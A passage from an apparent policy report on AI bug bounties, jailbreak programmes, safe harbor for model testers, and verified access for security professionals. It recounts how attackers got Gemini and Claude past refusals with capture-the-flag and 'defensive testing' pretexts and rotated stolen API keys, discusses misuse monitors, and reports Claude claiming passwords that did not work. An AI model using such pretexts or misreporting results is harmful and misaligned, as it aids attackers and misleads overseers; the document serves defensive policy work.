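In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got all five questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. The April agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

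Anthropic separates jailbreaks from security bugs in the same way. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code, while its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is by invitation. The invitation-only programme now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Anthropic's most capable models, and produces detailed information about biological threats. The maximum was $15,000 in 2024 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, $25,000 by July 2025. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic scores with an internal rubric.

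Participants also get a free model alias, a separate name for reaching a model with the same safeguards as the live product. This should do a lot to protect their accounts, because Anthropic gave them the alias for attacking the model and so has little reason to suspend anyone for sending dangerous prompts through it. The programme's public terms have no safe harbor clause, but they limit the alias to "authorized red-teaming activities", which implies that Anthropic authorizes the red teaming. Participants should still look for an explicit promise of safe harbor in whatever they sign.

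In return, participants in Anthropic's programme give up most of their freedom to publish. They can say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to disclose the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic can use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since publishing the questions would spoil the next test. But the terms also rule out Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to let testers publish a general account of a flaw once it is fixed. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks has no confidentiality agreement. Biology may need stricter terms, but allowing a general account would do Anthropic little harm beyond some embarrassment.

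A researcher who wants to publish can skip the programme and report the same kind of jailbreak through Anthropic's open form. The form's instructions don't mention payment or protection. She therefore has to choose between the programme, which offers access meant for testing and a possible $35,000, and the freedom to write about what she finds.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at xAI or at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Developers without such a bounty may still respond to reports, as DeepSeek did to CERT's.

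### Ordinary harmful answers and bias

The student's jailbreak falls outside all these paid programmes. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Google's 2025 rules also excluded harmful answers already available online. The student's forgery instructions would probably count as this kind of information.

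That is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreaks to pay for, but it works badly for bias. The chatbot's worse medical advice in Yoruba, for example, harms users without helping any attacker. None of these programmes lists bias among the findings it pays for, and Google's 2025 rules explicitly excluded factually inaccurate answers. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Bad medical advice meets the first condition but probably not the second, because fixing it would mean improving the model's Yoruba in general.

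Google sends reports of content problems to a separate channel for its AI products, and OpenAI's 2024 rules directed them to a feedback form. Anthropic and xAI take them by email. Microsoft accepts them through the same portal as security bugs if the reporter selects "AI derived harm", but doesn't pay for them. A single portal is better because a researcher who isn't sure what kind of flaw she has found can still send it to the right place.

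A researcher could still break Microsoft's rules by reporting harmful output from Copilot. The code of conduct tells participants not to share material involving pornography, graphic violence or criminal activity, yet a report that Copilot produces such material would normally include an example. Microsoft surely didn't mean to forbid the evidence for reports it asks for, and its safe harbor covers good-faith violations, but it should add an exception to the code.

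The table compares the four kinds of finding. Dates in brackets show when the company posted or revised the terms, or when someone recorded them.

| Finding | Accepted? | Paid? | Covered by a safe harbor? | Publishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bugs | Yes, at all six developers | Up to $172,000 at OpenAI (Nov 2026), $30,000 for Microsoft's Copilot (Oct 2026) and $20,000 at xAI | Yes at Microsoft (Nov 2026), Anthropic (May 2026) and OpenAI (July 2024); no clause at X (March 2025) | Microsoft: after a fix, with exploit details 30 days later. Anthropic: after written confirmation. OpenAI: after approval, which it aimed to give within 90 days (July 2024) |
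| Agent hijacking | OpenAI: if it works half the time (March 2026). Google: if it changes a victim's account (Oct 2025). Microsoft: if it affects other users (Oct 2026). Anthropic: if the fault is in its code (May 2026) | Up to $7,500 at OpenAI; up to $30,000 at Google | Yes at Microsoft; at OpenAI, under its security bounty's rules; no clause in Google's older rules (March 2025) | Mostly as for security bugs |
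| Universal jailbreaks | By invitation at OpenAI and Anthropic, for biological threats; Anthropic also has an open form | $50,000 at OpenAI (July 2026); up to $35,000 at Anthropic | No clause in either programme's public terms | Only with consent at Anthropic, even after a fix; OpenAI's agreement covers all findings (April 2026) |
| Ordinary harmful outputs and bias | Usually, by email, form or portal | No | Yes at OpenAI (July 2024); unclear at Microsoft; nothing specific at Anthropic or xAI | Usually no special agreement, though Microsoft's confidentiality terms may apply |

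### Reports invited without protection for the testing

Anthropic's rules show the problem most clearly. In its disclosure policy of February 2025, Anthropic excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", but welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives an email address for them. Its bounty policy of May 2026 does much the same. In both, the safe harbor covers people who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy". The student can't be sure that this includes her, because the policy excludes what she did.

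The researcher is unlikely to end up in court over this. Anthropic would look foolish suing someone over a report it had asked for, and her lawyer could point to the invitation as evidence that it tolerated the testing. But she has to guess at this, and Anthropic could settle it with one sentence. This uncertainty also gives her less reason to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, since she may not be protected even if she waits.

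xAI asks for reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection at its safety address, again without any promise about the testing. Together with the automated reply that Barton-Cooper received from that address, this gives researchers little encouragement to write. The X rules do contain one useful commitment, which is that X won't apply changes to its terms retroactively.

Google's 2025 bounty rules have no safe harbor clause and instead require testers to obey the law. But testers are in a somewhat better position than those rules suggest, because Google has also pointed researchers to an exceptions clause in its policy on prohibited uses. An exception makes a test less likely to breach that policy, though Google decides when one applies.

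In 2024, OpenAI did not pay bounties for jailbreaks, but its bounty rules rightly extended the company's safe harbor to research on model issues that followed the policy. OpenAI has changed its bounties considerably since then, so researchers should check that the current rules still include this protection before relying on it.

Other developers should do the same and protect research that their bounties don't cover. A company has good reasons to limit what it pays for, because rewards cost money and attract thousands of reports, many of them duplicates. Those reasons don't apply to a promise not to sue. Anthropic could keep jailbreaks out of its bounty and still protect anyone who reports one by email without having caused harm. It might worry that people would read this as permission to ask its models for anything, but it could exclude particular subjects, such as biological weapons, and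 direct people who want to test those to the invitation-based programme.

The programmes protect testers less against losing their accounts than against being sued. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of seven developers. Rewards have grown a lot since then, and OpenAI has started paying for safety flaws that aren't security bugs. But Microsoft's and Anthropic's bounty terms don't promise to keep a tester's account open or to restore it on appeal. A researcher whom Microsoft excludes from its bounty has 30 days to ask for a single review, which Microsoft itself decides. Microsoft also caps what participants can recover from it in any dispute over the programme at $100, half of what xAI allows.

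## How can a developer tell a researcher from an attacker?

Suppose a real forger types the student's story into the same chatbot an hour after she does. Both get the same instructions, and the company's logs contain two nearly identical conversations. The logs don't show what happens later, when the student writes a report and the forger takes a fake prescription to a pharmacy.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes hackers with apparent links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it helped after the hackers said they were playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people practice hacking. They later used the same excuse to get help with phishing and breaking into other software. Google notes that the same prompts would have been harmless from a real contestant.

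### What the text of a request can show

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from the request alone. They describe two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and then erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, although only the opening words differed.

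One proposal is to ignore the stated purpose and rate the technical content. A reviewer would ask how much of an attack the answer completes, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the attack requires, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often honest users ask for such help. This is a sensible way to decide what a model should answer, though an attacker can still split a job into pieces that each look harmless. It is much less useful for deciding whose account to protect, because a safety tester deliberately asks for things that other honest users rarely need.

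Better detectors have the same limitation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier on a large model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. The classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, against 72.7% for a monitor that read the text, at a setting meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions. But they trained it to recognize harmful requests and harmful help, so even a perfect version would flag both an attacker and a tester whose jailbreak worked.

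Even a 5% false alarm rate would overwhelm a company's reviewers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 sessions are harmful, and the classifier's detection and false alarm rates hold for whole sessions. It would catch 93 of the harmful sessions and could flag as many as 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. A company can set the classifier to flag fewer sessions, but it will then miss more attacks.

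### Who the person is

A verified name or university email address lets the company find and punish a person later, but it doesn't show why that person wants the model's answer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that targeted roughly 50 organizations. Investigators identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, so both would have passed a check of student status. Another attacker claimed to have collected genuine HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of accepted bug reports isn't good evidence of honest intent either.

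Criminals can also use other people's identities. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A financially motivated group used automated tools to get through identity checks, and tricked victims into completing real checks so that it could take over the verified sessions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often this happens. Because AI lets one person do what used to take a team, Anthropic no longer treats skill as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

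Identity checks exclude people without an institution, such as Southen, and people with good reasons to hide their names. Anthropic's bounty rules also exclude anyone on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions. The company probably has legal reasons for this, but a report from a student in Iran could be as useful as anyone else's. Companies that formally vet security professionals can ask for stronger evidence of identity, but few people would go through that for an afternoon of testing.

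### What the person says

Anyone can easily invent a research purpose. An Iranian state-backed group told Gemini that it was finishing a university project or writing a paper, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. This story was enough to get Claude to help them attack real companies and government agencies.

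Models may have learned to distrust claims of authorization, which hurts people who are telling the truth. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US contest in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization (for example, by saying that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of the rest.

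Students may have mentioned authorization mostly when asking for something sensitive, so the comparison doesn't prove that the claim caused the refusals. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claim of authorization, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop could be chance, since a model that refuses once may comply the next time. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, there is no sign that claiming authorization helped.

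A company learns almost nothing when a tester says "I'm a researcher," and much more when she says something it can check later. If she writes, "I will test forged prescriptions from this account until Friday and send you the results on Monday," the company will know by Tuesday whether she kept her word.

A developer should take testers' statements of purpose through a form or email, outside the conversation with the model. The student wanted to know what the chatbot would tell an ordinary user, and announcing her purpose in the prompt could have changed the answer. A developer that expects testers to explain themselves in the prompt will wrongly exclude those trying to run a realistic test.

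### What the person does

Good conduct is harder to fake because it requires an attacker to give something up. An attacker who reports a flaw will probably soon lose the use of it, and one who takes no data has none to sell. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules described their requirements as a way to "distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". The rules in the table are common in developers' policies, though the wording varies.

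| Rule | Reason for it | When the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Go no further than proof requires | Further access adds harm and proves nothing new. IBM forbids using one flaw to reach other systems | Mostly during the test, from logs |
| Keep no data | Data can leak from a tester's laptop too | Logs may record a download, but not whether she deleted her copies |
| Leave other people's accounts alone | Their owners never agreed to take part | During the test, if the company knows which accounts are hers |
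| Stay in scope | The company can't authorize tests of systems it doesn't control, and may need to keep fragile ones off limits | During the test |
| Report promptly | The company can act before someone else finds the flaw | Afterwards |
| Make no payment demand or threat | A report with a price attached is close to extortion. With a bounty, the company makes the offer | Afterwards |
| Obey the law | The company can't excuse a crime | Mostly afterwards, if at all |

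A developer can't check some of these rules without information that only the tester has. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty requires any "victim" accounts to be test accounts that the researcher owns. In the logs, an attack on the researcher's own second account may look exactly like an attack on a stranger's, so she should tell the developer which accounts are hers before she starts testing.

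The rules also fit break-ins much better than jailbreaks. The forger uses his own account, stays within the chatbot and touches nobody's data. He satisfies every rule in the table that the company can check while he is typing, because his misconduct takes place later, at the pharmacy.

The company could also look at what each person does after the jailbreak works. The student will probably repeat it in fresh conversations to measure how often it succeeds, or try it on unrelated subjects. The forger has the answer he wanted and is more likely to ask about paper and ink. This is only a guess, and a forger who knew what the company was looking for could imitate the student in a few minutes.

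Watching behavior over time works better against large operations. In the 2025 espionage campaign, each task looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The hackers' system made thousands of requests, peaking at several a second, and targeted about 30 organizations. But a researcher who automates her jailbreak tests can generate just as much traffic, so better evidence of an attack is that the requests involve getting into other people's computers.

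For jailbreaks, prompt reporting is probably the most informative of the seven rules. If the student writes to the company before it flags her account, she gives up a jailbreak she could have kept secret, but if she writes only after it bans her, she may be making an excuse. Even an early report doesn't prove that she is a researcher, since the extortionist said he had collected bounties for reporting flaws.

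### Marking research traffic

Since the company can't infer much from the prompts, it can ask testers to label their traffic. Anthropic's public bounty requires two labels. Researchers must open their accounts with their HackerOne email alias, which ends in "@wearehackerone.com". They must also include their HackerOne username in a header, a line of text attached to each request. The company can then find all of a researcher's tests in its logs and compare them with the researcher's report.

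Anyone can type somebody else's username into a header, so the header proves little until the company checks it against the email address on the account. People who test through an ordinary chat window also need extra software to add a header, but they can use an email alias without extra effort.

In Anthropic's invitation-only programme for jailbreaks on biological threats, participants open their accounts with the same kind of email alias. They test through a separate model alias, which identifies testing more reliably because the company knows that everything sent through it is supposed to be a test.

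A tester can also file a protocol, a short plan stating what she will test, from which accounts and until when. Longpre and colleagues' registration form is one example. An email can serve much the same purpose. GitHub says that contacting it before doing anything doubtful is "a significant factor" when it judges whether a violation was in good faith. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they start.

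Testers who don't want the company to know about a test in advance could leave a dated protocol with a university or another third party and reveal it only if the company suspends them. The protocol would not prevent a mistaken suspension, but it would show that they had planned the research beforehand.

A label can't show what a person does with the model's answers, and anyone who steals a registered researcher's key also gets the researcher's label. A company should therefore keep monitoring labeled accounts, but have someone read the file before suspending one.

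### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose a company's filters flag 2,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to researchers. The company could exempt anyone who claims a research purpose, or only accounts with a registration marker.

| | Exempt anyone who claims research | Exempt only marked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers exempted | 90 | 80 |
| Other people exempted | 380 | 4 |
| Researchers as a share of those exempted | 19% (90 of 470) | 95% (80 of 84) |
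| Researchers left out | 10 | 20 |

Requiring a marker instead of accepting claims leaves out 10 more researchers but exempts 376 fewer other people. It is the better rule if wrongly exempting one of those people does, on average, more than about one thirty-eighth as much harm as wrongly suspending a researcher. The harm is clearly above that level for weapons instructions, but it may not be for rude jokes, since most of the 380 are probably curious or bored. In that case, the company could stop suspending people over rude jokes.

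Accepting claims would also work less well once people found out about it. If all 1,900 others learned to claim a research purpose, researchers would make up less than 5% of those exempted. Some attackers would try to get markers too, but they would have to fool whoever issues them.

Researchers probably hold fewer than the assumed one in 20 flagged accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. If 5% of those had belonged to researchers, it would have banned 570,000 researchers' accounts, which is hard to believe. If only 10 of the 2,000 flagged accounts belonged to researchers, and both rules had the same error rates as before, researchers would make up about two-thirds of the marked accounts and about 2% of those exempted for claiming research.

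The 20 researchers without a marker would include people like the student, who had never heard of registration when she started. They need a way to appeal. If 15 of them won their appeals, 95 researchers would end up with working accounts, more than the 90 the company would exempt by accepting claims. Those 15 would still lose access while they waited for a decision.

Appeals correct some mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 and overturned 1,500, about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both. The figures cover bans for every reason, including opening an account from an unsupported country, and don't show how many involved researchers.

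A banned user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. But people can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. After a backlash, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...*. This matters particularly to testers because a silent downgrade could lead them to publish results about the wrong model.

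### Hard cases

An anonymous tester can't pass an identity check, but a company can still judge her conduct. It mostly needs to connect a report to the traffic behind it, which it can do with a username instead of a legal name. She may be willing to tell the company who she is but want her name kept from her employer or government. Anthropic promises not to disclose researchers' names without consent unless the law requires it. If she won't identify herself even to the company, it can reasonably refuse to let her test for weapons instructions, since it would have nobody to hold responsible, but it has little reason to refuse her a promise not to sue over a report of bad medical advice.

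Hobbyists tend to fail because they didn't plan anything. Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak has no protocol, no marker and perhaps no idea that a disclosure policy exists. The company should give a lot of weight to what she does next. If she reports the jailbreak the next day and hasn't used the model's answer for anything, the company should restore her account and tell her how to register.

Journalists and artists are often more interested in exposing a flaw than in helping to fix it. Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’...* that Longpre and colleagues wanted their 2024 proposal to cover both groups. But Anthropic presumes good faith only if a person tests for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the company. That condition could exclude a reporter who also wants a story, or an artist such as Southen, who wanted to know whether an image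 generator would copy artists' work.

Neither motive makes the testing more dangerous. It would be fairer for a developer to ask whether the journalists tested only what they needed to for the story and kept dangerous details out of print.

A competitor is more suspicious because it may want to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Google acknowledges that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids anyone to do it with Gemini without permission. A rival that is testing safeguards mainly needs harmful prompts and a count of how many got through. If it collects hundreds of thousands of good answers to ordinary questions, it is probably building a training set. The developer can see the difference in its logs, though a rival could hide some copying inside a large safety test. Competitors usually have lawyers and can ask for permission in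 advance, so it's reasonable to expect more paperwork from them than from a student. The developer shouldn't ignore a real flaw because of a rival's motive.

A researcher who publishes a working jailbreak immediately may have tested carefully but published recklessly. Anthropic's policy would require her to get written confirmation before publishing, and IBM recommends waiting until 30 days after a fix. The developer can fairly hold the publication against her if the method is dangerous, but its case is much weaker if she had reported the flaw months earlier and heard nothing. Either way, it would be better to judge the testing and the publication separately, so that a researcher who publishes too early doesn't also face a lawsuit over tests that harmed nobody.

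The last case, a researcher whose account runs an automated agent, will probably become the most common. Her agent may send thousands of requests overnight, break a task into pieces and claim to have authorization, all of which the hackers did in 2025. It may also do things she never asked for, such as opening a stranger's files. She is still responsible because she chose to run it, but the company should look at the limits she set. A researcher who gave her agent a list of permitted targets, a cap on requests and an instruction to stop when it found personal data was trying to avoid harm, unlike one who told it to find whatever it could.

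A researcher who tests with an AI agent can unintentionally break rules written for people. Anthropic tells researchers to avoid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic" but doesn't give a number, so she should ask for one before she starts. Her agent can easily add an identifying header to every request. It should keep claims of authorization out of the prompts, because Campbell and colleagues warn that they may cause extra refusals, and that an agent may fail without reporting it.

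She also needs to check the agent's findings before she reports them. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes told the hackers in the espionage campaign that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. An agent could similarly report a successful jailbreak that never happened.

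## How do developers verify security professionals who want fewer restrictions?

A penetration tester breaks into an organization's systems, with its permission, to find security flaws before criminals do. Suppose a hospital hires one to test its patient portal, and he asks a chatbot for code that exploits a known flaw in the portal. The chatbot's safeguards make it refuse, because a criminal could make the same request. The tester wants to use the chatbot as a tool, unlike the student, who was interested in the chatbot's own faults.

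Several developers now offer security professionals verified access, which means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented programmes. Google also has one, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual guardrails on hacking, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

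### Testing a model and using it to test something else

These programmes do not give users permission to jailbreak a model. People can easily misread them that way because security professionals use "red teaming" for both jailbreaking a model and testing the security of other systems. OpenAI lists red teaming among the approved uses, but only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. The model belongs to OpenAI, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply to everyone in the programme.

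Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* comes slightly closer because it covers bug bounty research that members do independently. A member could presumably use Claude to look for security holes in Anthropic's own website, which its public bounty invites people to attack. But permission to attack the site would come from the bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. The programme also relaxes only the safeguards against hacking, so it wouldn't cover the student's forged prescription.

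Companies use separate arrangements to authorize outsiders to test their models and defenses. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that the US and UK government testing institutes received one of the company's hacking models to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would attack OpenAI's defenses using its models.

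Some projects could count as both activities. A researcher might build her own AI agent and use a model to write hidden instructions that hijack the agent. She owns the agent, so the work looks like an approved use. But if the agent runs on OpenAI's model, she is also attacking something OpenAI owns. She should get OpenAI's written agreement first.

Verified access can also spoil a test of the model, because the tester sees what a trusted user gets instead of what the public gets. OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on until a member switches to the lighter ones, so members can still test the ordinary safeguards.

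### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot on 5 February. OpenAI justified the programme by saying that a request alone doesn't reveal the user's intent. Researchers who wanted the most permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI prohibited members from stealing data, making malware, or running destructive or unauthorized tests.

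In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many it admitted, but two days after the release it named 17 participating companies, eight of which were banks or investment firms.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each access level allowed in May. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in widely used web software. The standard model refused, but for a verified user the same model wrote the exploit and tested it locally. When OpenAI then asked it to run the exploit against a live website, the standard model refused even for the verified user, while the specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied.

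Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on general models for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds access to the specialized models, for penetration testing and writing exploits.

The difference between Blue and Red is large for the hospital's tester. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue isn't meant for these tasks and may still help someone who reviews code, but it offers almost nothing to a person who needs a working attack.

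Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. OpenAI says some individuals have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for one.

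OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organizations. They fill in an intake form and pass a business check run by the verification company Persona, and OpenAI decides whether they are suitable. Those with Red must also require their staff to use single sign-on, so that the employer controls every login.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires a further approval, and by default OpenAI accepts requests through the model's programming interface only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. OpenAI has reason to be careful. Shao reports that the company's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the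 scope that researchers set, which adds a check that doesn't depend on the customer's honesty.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April it gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations because it considered the model too good at exploiting flaws for a wide release. Its verification programme then covered other Claude models, with a single level of access. Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

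| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Code review, malware analysis, patch checking | Identity check and hardware key, or a business check |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, description of the work |
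| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional standing, stricter account security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

A testing firm needs one strong credential in its own name to qualify for Red Team Access. This can be a recent CVE credit (public recognition for finding a vulnerability), the authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or a testing accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and proof of recent work.

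A company's own red team must prove that its employer takes security seriously, for example with a recognized security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also needs certified staff, public work or a redacted test report.

Individuals can obtain only Defense Access, for which they need a government photo ID, a description of their work and possibly a live selfie. Oddly, this means a bounty hunter with a hundred CVE credits can't apply for Red Team Access, while a firm could qualify with one. The bounty hunter could found a company, but Anthropic would learn very little more about him from its registration number.

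Still, Anthropic's Defense Access reduces blocking for individuals on the latest Mythos models, while OpenAI's individual tier doesn't loosen restrictions on OpenAI's best models. Defense Access also covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, which is much of what a bounty hunter needs.

Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and anything the user says is malicious.

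Anthropic's approval covers only a member's own systems by default, so the tester's firm needs a second approval to serve customers such as the hospital. The second approval takes about a week. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves, and the hospital may see only the finished report.

OpenAI's rules are harder to follow. They allow tests of other people's systems with explicit authorization, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which fairly describes what a penetration testing firm sells. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for external work, so such a firm should ask which programme it belongs in before accepting a job that depends on the model.

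### What the checks achieve

Verification lets the company hold a specific person responsible. Someone who loses an ordinary account can open another with a new email address, but they can't easily get a second passport to pass verification again, which should deter many casual misusers.

The security rules matter at least as much, because an attacker who can't get verified may try to steal a verified user's account. A stolen password is useless without the hardware key. Anthropic makes approved organizations replace API keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December. With rules like these, the political hacker who ran a month-long campaign with other people's API keys would have had to keep stealing new ones.

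These measures don't stop a member from lending his access to a friend, since he can hand over the hardware key too. User limits and employer-controlled logins make lending harder in organizations. But some conditions are only promises. For example, Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to "attest" that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices. A false attestation gives Anthropic a good reason to remove the organization, but probably only after the access has been misused.

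Credentials are even weaker evidence, as suggested by the case of the extortionist who claimed to have earned genuine bounties. A bank's security engineer could also pass every check and misuse the model a year later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse," and the company also relies on its other safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep monitoring people they have approved. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. OpenAI may temporarily revoke API access to some models if suspicious activity passes a threshold.

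A company can also avoid deciding whether to trust many defenders by not giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Anthropic's scanning tool works this way. A hospital that only wants its software fixed may be better off with a scanner than with a verified account, but a scanner doesn't help a tester who has to prove that an attack works.

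Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its rejection rate or the number of verified members it later caught misusing a model. The lack of public abuse cases is weak evidence that there haven't been any, because the current tiers are only a few months old and a company has little reason to publicize that it approved a criminal. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, so it could reasonably do the same for this programme.

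### Defenders who still get blocked

The case for verified access is that ordinary safeguards hinder useful work, and there is decent evidence that they do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defense, and Campbell and colleagues found the same problem in their study of refused prompts.

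Verification doesn't always prevent refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test, so even people who had passed the strictest checks could expect a refusal more than two times in five. Its successor largely fixed this problem. Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may still block work that their tier allows.

Some applicants pass the identity check and get refused anyway. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that support staff couldn't tell him what was wrong and said Anthropic's programme had verified him instantly. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing Daybreak Blue a day after getting it.

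People mostly visit a support forum when they have a problem, so these threads can't show how often this happens. But OpenAI has confirmed the main points. It removed some individuals' access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, apologized for its error, and asked them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

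The security rules can also block people who have done nothing wrong. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April said his work email account couldn't use the login protection that OpenAI now requires. Support suggested a personal account, but OpenAI refused to verify it. According to OpenAI's help pages, accounts managed by an employer can't use the protection.

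OpenAI could tell applicants which broad requirement they failed, such as identity, location or account history, while keeping the details secret from attackers. Applicants who don't know what went wrong can't correct a mistake, and may reasonably wonder whether one was made.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers are the most obviously disadvantaged, because both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organizations. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies with large compliance budgets but leaves the volunteers who maintain open-source software exposed. Many of those companies depend on the volunteers' code, so they aren't fully protected either.

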